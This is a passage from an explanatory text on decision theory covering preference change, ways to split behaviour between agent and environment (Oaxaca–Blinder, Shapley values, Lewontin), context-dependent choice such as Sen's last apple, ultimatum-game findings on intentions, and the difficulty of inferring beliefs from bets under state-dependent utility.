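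Suppose a buyer starts to care about efficiency, and her preference between two equally efficient cars changes. Dietrich and List allow two responses to this apparent violation of the assumptions. If salience is a psychological fact that we can measure separately, perhaps by asking buyers what they think about, then the buyer is a counterexample. Or we could decide that we had divided up the dimensions wrongly, and redraw them until the assumptions held. On that reading nothing could count against the model. Sobel made the same complaint about Stigler and Becker's freely chosen commodities.

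Dietrich and List's main real-world example is American voting. In 1960, income and class strongly predicted how people voted. By 2000, race and related social issues had become more important, and several states had switched from mostly Democratic to Republican or the reverse. Dietrich and List explain this by a change in the salient dimensions. But they admit that the parties' positions may have moved too, in which case a voter who switched parties could be the same agent in a new environment. Similarly, they say that drivers turned against large cars when climate change became a political issue, but fuel was also getting more expensive. They think one could presumably find a change in preferences after allowing for the price of fuel, which would be the right comparison, but they don't make it.

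### How the rest of the ranking adjusts

A change in one preference often forces changes in others. Suppose a reader ranks fantasy above crime and crime above science fiction. Then she reads a science fiction novel so good that she ranks science fiction above fantasy. To keep her preferences transitive, she must also rank either science fiction above crime or crime above fantasy. Either way, she reverses two of her three original comparisons, so we can't choose between the two new rankings by their closeness to the old one.

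Sven Ove Hansson developed a model for such cases based on a theory of how people should revise their beliefs. In his model, the agent changes her preferences as little as possible, and some alternatives move more easily in her ranking than others. The reader has been reconsidering science fiction, so she moves it and leaves fantasy above crime.

In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2013) compares Hansson's model with Bradley's and argues that Bradley's is unrealistic, leaves out an important way in which preferences change, and ignores useful information in the agent's own preferences, such as how similar a new ranking would be to the old one and whether the old one had gaps. He also argues that Bradley's model may give misleading advice if measures of similarity are added to it.

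The objection about gaps is strong. Bradley's formulas require a probability and a desirability for every proposition under consideration, and few people have a settled view about everything they might choose. Bradley says that he works with agents who have an opinion on everything because it is simpler, and that he hopes to derive a theory for real people from that case. He suggests representing someone who hasn't made up her mind by a set of probability and desirability functions, one pair for each way she might make it up.

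The objection about similarity depends on why we should want people to change as little as possible. Strohmaier and Messerli report three of the reasons that defenders of this principle give: rebuilding a ranking takes effort, people have invested effort in the preferences they already have, and they need stable preferences to make plans. These are reasons for a person not to revise her preferences more than she has to, but they are weaker evidence about what happened to Neil, who may have changed his mind about many things at once. In any case, the two approaches overlap. *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* shows that, for agents with precise probabilities and under suitable conditions, we can derive Bayesian conditioning from the requirement to change preferences as little as possible.

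Hansson and Bradley both take the initial change as given and work out what should follow from it. If the reader now prefers science fiction to fantasy, they can say how she should rank crime, but they don't explain why she liked the novel.

### How much each contributed

Suppose that we know what changed, and that both the agent and the environment did. We may still want to know how much of the difference in behaviour is due to each. Two employees work the following hours of overtime per week (the numbers are invented):

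| | Flat pay | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 9 |

Ana's 2 hours under flat pay and Ben's 9 hours under the bonus differ by 7 hours. We can divide up this difference by going from 2 to 9 in two steps, changing the person in one step and the pay scheme in the other.

| | Due to the environment | Due to the agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce the bonus, then replace Ana with Ben | 2 | 5 | 7 |
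| Replace Ana with Ben, then introduce the bonus | 6 | 1 | 7 |

If we introduce the bonus first, most of the difference seems to be due to Ben. If we replace Ana first, most of it seems to be due to the bonus. The two orders disagree because the bonus adds 6 hours to Ben's overtime but only 2 to Ana's. The size of the interaction is the difference between these effects:

$$(9-3)-(4-2) = 4$$

Those 4 hours appear only when Ben and the bonus are both present, so whichever we change last gets the credit for them.

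### Reporting the interaction separately

We could avoid choosing an order by giving the 4 hours a line of their own. Economists do this in the threefold version of the *Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition*, named after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who both published work on wage gaps in 1973. Write a person's overtime as $a + bx$, where $x$ is 0 under flat pay and 1 under the bonus. For Ana, $a$ and $b$ are both 2. For Ben, $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 6. Starting from Ana under flat pay, the difference is

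$$\underbrace{b_{\text{Ana}}}_{2} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{Ben}}-a_{\text{Ana}})}_{1} + \underbrace{(b_{\text{Ben}}-b_{\text{Ana}})}_{4} = 7$$

So 2 hours come from the environment, 1 from the agent, and 4 from their interaction. This is more informative than either two-part split, because the manager can see that the bonus and the person have much more effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

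But the answer still depends on where we start. If we start from Ben with the bonus, removing the bonus loses 6 hours of overtime, and replacing Ben with Ana loses 5. These add up to 11, so the interaction must be −4 to bring the total back to 7. Ana and Ben work the same hours as before, but the environment's contribution has risen from 2 to 6 and the interaction has become negative.

Whether there is an interaction can depend on how we measure behaviour. If Ben worked 6 hours of overtime under the bonus instead of 9, the bonus would add 2 hours to Ana's overtime and 3 to his, an interaction of 1 hour. But it would double both people's overtime, so there would be no interaction if we measured its effect in percentages. Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If Ben wanted a fixed amount of extra money each week, the bonus would let him earn it in less time. He would then work less while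 Ana worked more, and no change of scale could make the bonus have the same effect on both.

In practice, an economist who has seen only Ana under flat pay and Ben under the bonus knows the 2 and the 9 but has to estimate the other two numbers. Usually she compares groups, and uses the differences among people within each group to estimate how people would respond to each kind of pay. The estimates will be wrong if, say, the people on the bonus had asked for it because they wanted to work more.

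The method also doesn't determine which part belongs to the agent. In studies of wages, $x$ usually describes the worker, such as their schooling, and $b$ describes the labour market, such as how much employers pay for that schooling. In the overtime example, $x$ describes the environment and $b$ describes the person.

### Averaging over the orders

Another proposal is to average the two orders. The environment gets 2 hours in one order and 6 in the other, so its share is 4. The agent gets 5 and 1, so its share is 3. The shares add up to 7, and they don't depend on whether we start from Ana or Ben. They are called *Shapley values*, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing what a group of people earn together.

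Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing, and two factors that always make the same difference get equal shares. The fourth condition is more technical: when two problems are combined, each factor's share is the sum of its shares in the two. These conditions are sensible for dividing money. If one manager designed the bonus, another hired Ben, and the firm wanted to divide a prize between them, a 4 to 3 split would be reasonable.

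The shares, however, depend on how many factors we count. With two factors, the rule gives each its separate effect and half of the interaction. Suppose that the bonus has an effect only if the building stays open late, and that it did stay open late for Ben but not for Ana under flat pay. Counting the bonus and the opening hours separately gives us three factors. Neither of these two adds anything without the other, together they add 2 hours for Ana, and all three factors together add 7. The 4 hours of interaction now require all three factors, so the rule divides them equally among the three.

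| | Agent | Bonus | Opening hours | Environment in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment as one factor | 3 | – | – | 4 |
| Environment as two factors | 2⅓ | 2⅓ | 2⅓ | 4⅔ |

Ben's share has fallen because we described the building in more detail. We could bring back 3 and 4 by grouping the bonus and the opening hours together before dividing anything. But then, as with the donor's wealth, the shares would depend on where we draw the line between agent and environment, even though the hours are the same.

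The shares also don't predict the effect of changing the agent or the environment. If the manager cancels the bonus, Ben will work 6 fewer hours, although the bonus's share is 4. If she replaces Ben with someone like Ana, she will lose 5 hours, although Ben's share is 3.

### Denying that there are shares

The biologist Richard Lewontin thought it was often a mistake to ask how much each cause contributed to an event. In *Annotation*, a short article on the genetics of human traits, Lewontin (1974) argued that the question makes no sense when the causes interact. If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, we can count how many bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't divide the wall between them in this way.

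Neil's move may be like the second wall. Suppose he would have stayed at the bank if the university hadn't raised its salaries, and also if he hadn't come to care less about money. Then both changes were necessary for the move. The Shapley rule would assign half the responsibility to each, but it would do the same for any two changes that were both necessary, so we learn nothing about Neil in particular from the split.

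Lewontin mainly criticized the *analysis of variance*, a statistical method that divides up the variation in a whole population. Its results depend on how common each kind of person and each environment is, so studying many people instead of a single event doesn't avoid the problem. For example, half the employees of a large firm might behave exactly like Ana and half exactly like Ben, while the firm decides at random who gets the bonus.

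| Proportion on the bonus | Variation due to agents | Due to the environment | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| 90% | 75% | 20% | 5% |

Overtime seems to depend mostly on the environment when few people get the bonus and mostly on personality when nearly everyone does, even though each employee responds to the bonus in the same way in both cases. The figures for the sticklebacks have the same limitation, since testing the same fish in more varied conditions could give a different percentage.

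The philosopher Robert Northcott takes Lewontin's criticism further, arguing that analysis of variance would be a poor way to measure the strength of causes even without the problem Lewontin raised. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples blur the difference between an effect and a measurable factor. Ben's working more than Ana at the same pay is an effect. It could be due to his debts, his empty flat or his liking for the job, and we would need a separate investigation to find out which.

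Lewontin is right about the 7 hours, but only because the interaction is large. If Ben worked 5 hours under the bonus instead of 9, the bonus would add 2 hours for both people, Ben would work 1 hour more than Ana under either scheme, and we would get the same numbers in either order. We could then correctly say that 2 hours of the 3-hour difference were due to the bonus. With a small interaction, the two orders give nearly the same answer, and it would be pedantic to refuse to divide the difference. It is therefore reasonable to report the range. In the original table, between 2 and 6 hours are due to the environment, and between 1 and 5 to the agent.

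Even when the hours can't be divided into shares for the person and the bonus, we can still say what difference each makes. The bonus, for example, makes Ben work 6 more hours and Ana 2 more. Lewontin recommended studying the *norm of reaction*, the biologists' term for how each kind of organism turns out in each environment. For Ana and Ben, it is the original table. Anyone with the table can work out what will happen if the manager cancels the bonus, hires another Ana, or does both.

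### A rule for everyday explanations

People often explain each other's behaviour without such a table. In 1967, the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed the *covariation model*, which says that people roughly explain an action by looking at what it varies with. If a colleague wonders why Ben worked 9 hours of overtime this week, she can compare those hours with three other things.

| Comparison | Kelley's name for it | What she finds |
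|---|---|---|
| Other people under the bonus | Consensus | Ana works 4 hours, so consensus is low |
| Ben under other kinds of pay | Distinctiveness | He works 3 hours under flat pay, so distinctiveness is high |
| Ben under the bonus in other weeks | Consistency | Not in the overtime table |

If Ben works long hours only this week, something about the week probably explains it, such as a deadline. If he does it every week he is on the bonus, the next step is to compare him with other people on the bonus and with himself under other kinds of pay. If everyone works long hours under the bonus and Ben works short hours without it, the bonus explains his long hours. If hardly anyone else works long hours and Ben does so under every kind of pay, something about Ben explains them. In fact, few others work long hours and Ben does so only under the bonus, so the explanation is the combination of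 Ben and the bonus.

This is the correct conclusion, and she didn't need to divide up any hours to reach it. But the rule leaves out a comparison she needs to know how large the interaction is. She has looked at Ben under both schemes and Ana under the bonus, but not at Ana under flat pay. If Ana worked no overtime under flat pay, the bonus would add 4 hours for her and 6 for Ben, so it would affect them in much the same way. If she worked 4 hours under flat pay, the bonus wouldn't change her hours. Consensus, distinctiveness and consistency would be the same in both cases.

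Kelley modelled the rule on the analysis of variance, and its results similarly depend on the choice of comparisons. If the colleague works in a team of people like Ben, she will find high consensus and conclude that the bonus explains his hours, but if her teammates are like Ana, she will conclude that Ben is unusual. Comparing Ben with only one other person would also give her very weak evidence of consensus.

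Often people have seen the action only once and can't make any of these comparisons. They tend to attribute too much of it to the person. Suppose a teacher tells a student which side to take in a classroom debate. Even listeners who know this are inclined to think that the student believes what she says. They would learn more about her opinions by listening when she can choose her side.

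## Motives that depend on the available options and on other people's intentions

We can't learn much about a person's motive from her choice without knowing what else she could have done. But the other options can also affect what she wants to do, so she can look inconsistent even if her motives never change.

### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest at a dinner party. The fruit bowl comes round with one apple in it. She would like the apple, but she doesn't want to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Let $x$ be taking nothing, $y$ taking a particular apple, and $z$ taking another apple just like it, and write $C$ for what she chooses from a menu:

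$$C(\{x,y\}) = x, \qquad C(\{x,y,z\}) = y$$

She chooses $x$ over $y$ on one occasion and $y$ over $x$ on the other, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. No ranking of the three options explains both choices. Yet her motives are the same on both occasions, because each time she likes apples and wants to be polite.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that we can't tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. An onlooker who saw only the menus and the guest's choices would think the guest was confused, but knowing about table manners would have let the onlooker predict both choices.

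A menu can also affect a choice by changing the chooser's beliefs. In 1957, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders salmon when the menu offers only salmon and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. The usual explanation is that a restaurant that serves frog's legs probably has a good cook, so he trusts it with a steak. If a friend had already told him that the cook was excellent, he would have ordered steak from the short menu as well. The guest, by contrast, learns nothing about the apples from seeing a second one.

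The way someone simplifies a choice can also make her violate the axiom. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who crosses off any hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another on the list, then chooses among the rest by a more complicated rule. Suppose she would pick the Carlton over the Astor. If the list also includes the Bristol, which has more stars than the Carlton and costs less, she crosses off the Carlton and may then pick the Astor over the Bristol.

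We can tell from the guest's choices that she isn't doing this. Rubinstein and Salant show that if adding a new option makes someone who chooses like the traveller switch from her old choice to something other than the new option, she never makes the old choice when the new option is available. Adding the second apple makes the guest switch from "nothing" to the first apple. If she chose like the traveller, she would therefore always take something when the second apple was available. But she would take nothing if the second apple were alone in the bowl. So choices that violate the weak axiom can still rule out an explanation.

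### Relabelling the options

We can make the guest consistent by describing her options more fully. Choosing $y$ meant taking the last apple when the bowl held one, and taking an apple and leaving one when it held two. She prefers taking an apple and leaving one to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple. This ranking produces both choices, and she no longer violates the axiom because $y$ now stands for two different options.

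This repair is too permissive, because it works for everyone. Suppose someone picks tea when offered tea or coffee, but coffee when offered tea, coffee or juice, for no reason. We could say that he prefers tea from a menu of two to coffee from a menu of two, and coffee from a menu of three to tea from a menu of three. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, give the general recipe of replacing each option $x$ on a menu $K$ with the pair $(x,K)$. Each new option then appears on only one menu, so no one can violate the weak axiom, since a violation means choosing differently between the same two options on different menus. For the same reason, we can learn nothing from his past choices about what he will choose from a new menu, because every option on it is new.

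So we can test the claim that someone has a single ranking only if we also make a claim about what her options are. Dietrich and List compare this to a problem in astronomy. In the 19th century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, and Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on it. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory explained the orbit without it. But Le Verrier had earlier explained the odd orbit of Uranus in the same way, and that time astronomers found the planet, Neptune. Similarly, relabelling the apple is reasonable if we can find other signs that the guest cares about leaving something for other people, such as if she also leaves the last biscuit.

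John Broome proposed that we may relabel two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that could give a rational person a reason to prefer one to the other. If the guest takes the last apple, nobody else can have one, and a rational person can care about that, so we may relabel her options. But it is hard to see how the presence of juice could give anyone a reason to prefer coffee to tea, so the tea drinker is still inconsistent.

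Many economists would object that Broome's limit brings a judgement about reasons into a theory that was supposed to do without one. They want to call people rational if their preferences are consistent, whatever those preferences are for. With the limit, they would have to decide what a rational person could care about before they could check whether anyone's preferences were consistent.

Broome would agree that they have to decide this, and he thinks it is a problem for their view of rationality. He distinguishes moderate followers of David Hume, who require preferences to be consistent, from extreme ones, who require hardly anything. Dietrich and List (2012) report in *Where do preferences come from?* that he argues the moderate view collapses into the extreme one, because if we refuse to judge reasons, we have no grounds to stop anyone from relabelling, and then consistency rules nothing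 out.

This is a good reply if we want to know whether someone is rational, but not if we want to know why she acts as she does. Suppose a superstitious guest won't take fruit from a bowl of thirteen pieces. If nobody could have a reason to care about the number, then by Broome's limit a pear from a bowl of thirteen is the same option as a pear from a bowl of twelve, and she is inconsistent if she takes one but refuses the other. But she does care about the number, and anyone who knows this can predict what she will do. To find out her motives, we have to distinguish the options as she does, however silly her reasons are.

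### Choosing by properties

Dietrich and List try to do this with their 2016 model. In their earlier model of preference change, a buyer cared about some dimensions of a car, such as its convenience, and not others. The 2016 model also includes properties that an option has only in relation to its surroundings, such as being the last apple in the bowl.

An agent chooses in a *context* $K$, which is a menu and anything else about the situation that might matter, such as whether music is playing. Let $P(x,K)$ be the set of properties that option $x$ has in that context. An apple is sweet whatever else is in the bowl, but it is the last apple only if the bowl holds no others. The set can also include facts about the context itself, such as the presence of chocolate on the table, and these are the same for every option.

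The agent cares about only some of these properties. Let $S(K)$ be the set of properties that motivate her in context $K$. She sees each option as a bundle of the motivating properties that it has:

$$x_K = P(x,K)\cap S(K)$$

She then chooses an option whose bundle she ranks at least as high as any other option's on the menu. The properties that motivate her may change with the context, but her ranking of the bundles stays the same.

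Dietrich and List object to defining the options as bundles of motivating properties from the start, though this might seem simpler. They argue that we don't know which properties motivate someone until we have watched her choose. With that definition, we would also lose the fact that the guest is turning down the same apple she would take from a fuller bowl.

They illustrate the model with four guests choosing from a fruit basket. Bonnie cares only about size and takes the largest fruit. Pauline also prefers larger fruit, but she would rather have any fruit that isn't the last of its kind than one that is. Coco doesn't mind which fruit he gets unless he smells chocolate, which makes him hungry, and then he wants the largest. William chooses as politely as Pauline unless he smells chocolate, in which case he takes the largest fruit, as Bonnie does.

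| Basket | Bonnie | Pauline | Coco | William |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small apples, one big banana | Banana | Apple | Any | Apple |
| The same, and a small chocolate-covered pear | Banana | Apple | Banana | Banana |

Dietrich and List call Pauline's motivation *context-related*, because she cares about a property that depends on the context. They call Coco's *context-variant*, because he cares about different properties in different contexts. William's motivation is both, and Bonnie's is neither. Dietrich and List suggest that context-variant motivation is often a failure of rationality, as when rewording the options changes people's minds, and that context-related motivation is often more sophisticated, as when people follow a norm. They don't claim that either is always true.

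The model could explain anything if we could use any property. For instance, we could use the property of being option $x$ in context $K$, which would be unlimited relabelling again. So the economist has to list in advance the properties that might matter. She also can't say that Coco cares about different things in two contexts unless the contexts differ in a property on her list, such as whether there is chocolate.

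Dietrich and List prove that, given such a list, the model can explain an agent's choices if and only if they meet two conditions. First, if two options in a context have all the same listed properties, the agent is willing to choose both or neither. Second, the choices satisfy a version of revealed preference for bundles of these properties. Suppose bundle $B$ is on offer and, for each alternative bundle on offer, the agent chose $B$ in some context where that alternative was available. Then she must be willing to choose $B$ now.

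Suppose the list includes only size, politeness and chocolate. A guest always takes an apple from a basket of two small apples and two big bananas, but always takes a banana if there is a third banana. Every fruit is polite to take, so both baskets offer the same two bundles, "small and polite" and "big and polite". She chooses a different bundle from each basket, so the model can't explain her choices with this list. It could if the list also included the number of fruits.

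An assumption about the agent can also make the model testable. If at most three properties motivate her at a time, she can distinguish at most $2^3 = 8$ bundles, so she can't rank nine cakes without a tie.

### Two explanations of the same guest

Sen's guest could be like Pauline. Suppose she always cares about whether something is tasty and whether it is the last one, and she ranks the bundles as follows:

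$$\{\text{tasty}\} > \{\ \} > \{\text{tasty, last}\}$$

The empty bundle in the middle is taking nothing. She takes an apple from two and declines the last one.

Or she could be more like Coco. Suppose that she usually cares only about taste, but that a nearly empty bowl reminds her how much she has eaten, and she starts to care about sugar as well. Her ranking is

$$\{\text{tasty}\} > \{\ \} > \{\text{tasty, sugary}\}$$

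When there are two apples, she sees each of them as tasty and takes one. When there is only one, she sees it as sugary as well as tasty and declines it. The other people at the table can't tell from these choices whether she is being polite or dieting, but they could tell from other choices.

| What she can choose from | If she cares about taking the last one | If an empty bowl reminds her of her diet |
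|---|---|---|
| Two apples | Takes one | Takes one |
| One apple | Takes nothing | Takes nothing |
| One sugar-free sweet | Takes nothing | Takes the sweet |
| Two apples, after the host remarks on how much everyone has eaten | Takes one | Takes nothing |

The sweet is the last one but has no sugar in it, and the apples after the host's remark are sugary but neither is the last. (The final row assumes that the remark reminds her of her diet as an empty bowl would.)

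Where she chooses to sit could also be evidence. Dietrich and List mention an alcoholic who stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he would start to care about the tempting properties of the wine. If the guest is thinking about her diet before dinner and knows that a full bowl will make her forget it, she may ask to sit near the emptier bowl. If she only cares about manners, she would rather sit near the fuller one, because she can politely take an apple from it.

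These choices distinguish between two particular explanations, but they can't show in general whether a person's concerns change with the context. We could say that the dieter starts to care about sugar when the bowl is nearly empty, or that she always cares about taste, sugar and how full the bowl is, and dislikes sugary things only in combination with a nearly empty bowl. Dietrich and List prove that we can always rewrite an explanation in this second way, so that the agent cares about the same properties in every context, without changing the choices it implies.

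The rewritten explanation may be less useful for predicting what she will do somewhere new. Suppose she goes to a café with calorie counts on the wall, and we have reason to think these remind people of their diets. If her concerns change with the context, we can predict that she won't order cake, because we already have a ranking in which taking nothing is better than something tasty and sugary. On the rewritten explanation, the calorie counts are part of a new bundle, "tasty, sugary and next to a calorie count", and we don't know where she ranks it.

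But the prediction could be wrong if something in the café affects her in a way we haven't seen before. Dietrich and List point out that if we have never watched someone choose when luxury goods were on offer, we can't know whether luxury changes what she cares about. Predictions are safer when we have seen her choose in many different contexts.

When several explanations fit the same choices, Dietrich and List suggest preferring one that uses few motivating properties and changes them little between contexts, though these two aims can conflict. They also suggest using evidence other than choices, such as what people say. They think people may know better what they care about than what made them care about it. For example, the guest might tell us that she is thinking about sugar without realising that the empty bowl reminded her. However, she might also say out of politeness that she is on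 a diet when she is not.

### What the other person could have done

The guest's manners depend on her own options, but people also respond to the options that someone else had. If a friend arrives an hour late, we mind more if he could have caught an earlier train.

In an *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide some money between himself and a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way, and if she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about her own money would accept any offer above zero. A responder who rejects one must have another motive, but we can't tell which. She may dislike having less than the proposer, or she may want to punish him for trying to take advantage of her.

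Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, investigated these motives by varying what else the proposer could have offered. The proposer chose between two ways to divide 10 points. One was always 8/2 (8 points for him and 2 for the responder). The other was 5/5, 2/8 or 10/0, depending on the game. In a fourth game both offers were 8/2, so he had no real choice. The same 45 responders played all four games against different anonymous proposers, and said which offers they would accept before learning the proposer's choice.

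| The proposer's other option | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
| 8/2 (no choice) | 18% |
| 10/0 | 9% |

In every row, the responder is choosing between 2 points for herself with 8 for the proposer, and nothing for either of them. If she cares only about how many points each person ends up with, she should make the same decision each time. For example, suppose that she values her own points but loses $\alpha$ for each point by which the proposer is ahead, as in a well-known model of inequality aversion by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Accepting is then worth

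$$2 - \alpha(8-2) = 2 - 6\alpha$$

and rejecting is worth 0. She rejects the offer if $\alpha$ is more than 1/3. Different responders can have different values of $\alpha$, but the value doesn't depend on what the proposer could have done, so the model predicts the same rejection rate in every row. Andreoni and Miller's utility functions, which also rank outcomes only by who gets how much, would make the same prediction. Falk and colleagues conclude that models of this kind can't fully explain why people punish unfair offers.

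These models may still be partly right. When the proposer had no choice, he couldn't have meant anything by offering 8/2, yet 18 percent of responders rejected it. Presumably most of them disliked the unequal division itself. When he could have offered 5/5, his choice looked selfish, and more than twice as many rejected it. When the alternative was 10/0, he had chosen the kinder of his two offers, and half as many rejected it as when he had no choice. When the alternative was 2/8, 27 percent rejected it, but that is only four more responders than when he had no choice, so it is weak evidence that people resent a proposer for not choosing 2/8.

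Suppose a responder rejects 8/2 when the proposer could have offered 5/5. If everyone who rejected 8/2 when the proposer had no choice also rejected it in this game, then 18 of the 44 percentage points, or about two in five rejections, would have occurred whatever he intended. So her rejection alone is weak evidence that she is punishing him. If we also know that she accepts 8/2 when he has no choice, we can be much more confident that she rejected it here because he could have offered 5/5.

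We still can't be sure that she cares about his intentions. Perhaps she always cares whether a proposer has turned down a fairer offer, which would be a context-related motive. Or perhaps her motivation is context-variant, and she thinks about equality only because she sees 5/5 among the possible offers. An experimenter could test this by tossing a coin to choose between 8/2 and 5/5. The responder would still see that 5/5 was possible, but the proposer wouldn't have turned it down. If she cares about intentions, she should be more willing to accept 8/2 when the coin chose it than when he did, whereas if she was only reminded of equality, she should reject it in both cases.

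Even if she does care about his intentions, she has to infer them from his choice and the options he had, just as we are trying to infer hers. A proposer who offers 8/2 instead of 10/0 may be kind, or he may be selfish and expect her to reject 10/0. Her motive for accepting can therefore depend on what she thinks his motive was, which in turn can depend on how he expected her to respond.

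## What choices cannot settle about beliefs, desires and rationality

The proposer's offer depends on both what he wanted and what he expected the responder to do, so she can infer one from the offer only if she knows the other. Anyone who tries to explain a choice has the same problem, because a choice is evidence of a belief or a desire only given the other.

Economists usually try to break this circle with bets. Suppose Rosa can choose between a voucher that pays 100 dollars if it rains tomorrow and one that pays 100 dollars if it stays dry. If she takes the rain voucher, she seems to think rain is more likely. Both vouchers pay the same amount, so we don't need to know how much she likes money, only that she wants it. If she doesn't mind which voucher she gets, she seems to think the chances are equal.

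### A prize that is worth more in the rain

This inference assumes that Rosa values 100 dollars equally in either kind of weather. But suppose she sells ice cream. On a wet day she earns nothing, so another 100 dollars would matter more to her. There are then at least two ways to explain why she is indifferent between the vouchers:

| Chance of rain | Chance of dry weather | Value of the prize in the rain | Value of the prize in the dry | Rain voucher | Dry voucher |
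|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 |

In the bottom row, she thinks it will probably stay dry, but money is worth three times as much to her if it rains. Her utility is *state-dependent*, meaning the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world.

We can't find out which row is right by offering her other sums. Write $u_s(x)$ for the value to her of $x$ dollars in state $s$. With her probabilities $p(s)$ as weights, as before, a bet that pays $x_s$ in state $s$ is worth

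$$\sum_s p(s)\,u_s(x_s)$$

Now take any other probabilities $q(s)$, as long as neither $p$ nor $q$ gives any state a probability of zero, and adjust the utilities to make up for the change:

$$w_s(x) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u_s(x)$$

Since $q(s)\,w_s(x)$ equals $p(s)\,u_s(x)$, every bet is worth the same as before. If we lower Rosa's probability of rain from 1/2 to 1/4, we double the value of money in the rain to compensate. Her probability of dry weather then rises to 3/4, so we multiply the value of money in dry weather by 2/3. Tsakas (2023) points out in *Belief identification by proxy* that even someone who knew all her preferences between bets couldn't tell which probabilities were hers.

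The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the standard account of how bets reveal beliefs, excludes the bottom row by assuming *state-independent utility*. This means that an outcome is worth the same to the agent whichever state occurs. His explicit postulates are weaker. The third implies that if Rosa prefers one sum to another, she also prefers it in any state that matters to her choices. The fourth requires that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event she would rather bet on. Rosa could satisfy both whichever row of the table describes her. The postulates help guarantee that some state-independent utility function fits her choices, but not that this is the utility function she actually has.

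### Mr. Smith's bets

The economist Robert Aumann objected to Savage's approach in a letter, using the example of a man whose wife is gravely ill. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) develops the example. Mrs. Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Before agreeing to the operation, she wants to know what her husband, a surgeon, thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to find out from his bets.

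If she lives, $x$ dollars will be worth $x$ to Mr. Smith. Baccelli considers four ways he might react if she dies.

| If she died, he would be | Value of $x$ dollars to him then | Chance he gives to her death | Chance his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | $\sqrt{x}$ | 1/2 | Depends on the stakes |
| Ascetic | $-x$ | 1/3 | Less than that of an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every $x$ | 1/2 | 0 |
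| Downhearted | $x/2$ | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Suppose the cautious husband can bet either on his wife's death or on an event with a chance of 1/10, such as her surviving and a one-in-five lottery ticket winning. If the prize is 100 dollars, the bet on her death is worth ½ × √100 = 5 to him and the other bet is worth 10. If the prize is 9 dollars, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9. So he seems to change his mind about which event is more likely when the prize changes. This violates Savage's fourth postulate, and the ascetic husband violates the third. But it is not irrational to become more careful with money after a bereavement.

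The other two husbands are more worrying because they satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so the decision theorist can't tell from their bets that anything is wrong. If Mr. Smith would be devastated by his wife's death, he won't give up a cent for money he would receive only if she died. The decision theorist will tell her that he is certain she will survive, when he thinks her chances are even.

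Savage admitted in his reply to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". An earlier paper, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), reports that some theorists saw no problem and regarded state-independent utility as a convenient convention. This is a good defence if we only want to predict which voucher Rosa will take, since both rows of her table lead to the same predictions. But Mrs. Smith wants to use her husband's beliefs to make her own decisions, as does an investor who asks a property expert about house prices. They need the actual beliefs, not a prediction of how the husband will bet or whether the expert will buy a house.

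### Starting from something the agent doesn't care about

Frank Ramsey had proposed a different way into the circle in *Truth and Probability*, an essay he wrote in 1926. He started with an *ethically neutral* proposition, one whose truth the agent doesn't care about in itself, such as that a certain coin lands heads. Suppose Rosa prefers a holiday to a bicycle, but is indifferent between these two gambles:

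- the holiday if the coin lands heads, and the bicycle if it lands tails
- the bicycle if it lands heads, and the holiday if it lands tails

If heads and tails mean nothing to her, she must think they are equally likely. We can then use the coin to measure her desires. If she would just as soon have a new oven as either gamble, the oven's utility is halfway between those of the holiday and the bicycle. Repeating this gives us utilities for other outcomes, and with those we can measure her belief in any other proposition $X$. If she is indifferent between $c$ for certain and a gamble that gives her $a$ if $X$ is true and $b$ if it is false, then

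$$p(X) = \frac{u(c)-u(b)}{u(a)-u(b)}$$

Baccelli argues that methods like Ramsey's don't solve the problem of state-dependent utility. If $X$ is rain and $a$ is 100 dollars, $u(a)$ may be different when it rains. We could count "100 dollars on a wet day" and "100 dollars on a dry day" as separate outcomes, as we did with the last apple. But then no outcome is available in both kinds of weather, so we have no common prize to bet with.

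We could compare the two outcomes if the coin decided the weather. Suppose Rosa could choose between two gambles. The first gives her a wet day with 100 dollars on heads and a dry day with no money on tails. The second gives her a dry day with 100 dollars on heads and a wet day with no money on tails. Both give her an even chance of a wet day, so her feelings about the weather cancel out. If she preferred the first, we would know that the money was worth more to her in the rain. But nobody can offer her these gambles. Ramsey remarked that we could discover how someone ranked every possible course of the world if we had the power of the Almighty and could persuade her that we had it.

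Later methods also rely on imaginary choices. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, for instance, use the preferences the agent would have if the states had probabilities that the theorist stipulates. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must go beyond actual choices in some such way.

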